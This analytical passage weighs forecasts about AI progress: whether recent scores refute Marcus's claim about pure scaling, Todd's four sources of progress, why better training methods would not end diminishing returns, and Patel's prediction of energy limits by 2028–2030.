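The scores are strong evidence against the prediction that AI in general would stop improving between 2022 and 2026. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that scaling alone is insufficient, because developers did not rely on scaling alone. Todd's central forecast in 2025 was that four sources of progress would continue through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the software that turns models into agents. That forecast has held so far, but only pre-training is scaling in the narrow sense. Marcus has since described the 2022 essay as a claim about pure scaling, and no company has tested that claim by enlarging its models while changing nothing else.

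Automated AI research would not show that returns to data and parameters had stopped diminishing either. Suppose automated researchers found a training method that reached the same loss with a hundredth of the compute. A developer could then train a much better model with the same compute as before, but each further improvement from adding parameters and text would again take more compute than the last. The method would lower the curve of loss against compute, and the new curve could flatten just as the old one did.

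In July 2025, in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, Patel predicted that AI companies would run out of the energy needed to keep expanding frontier training by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. That forecast is unresolved, and it is compatible with his newer one. If compute grows more slowly and AI keeps improving at the present rate, better methods will have to account for more of the improvement.
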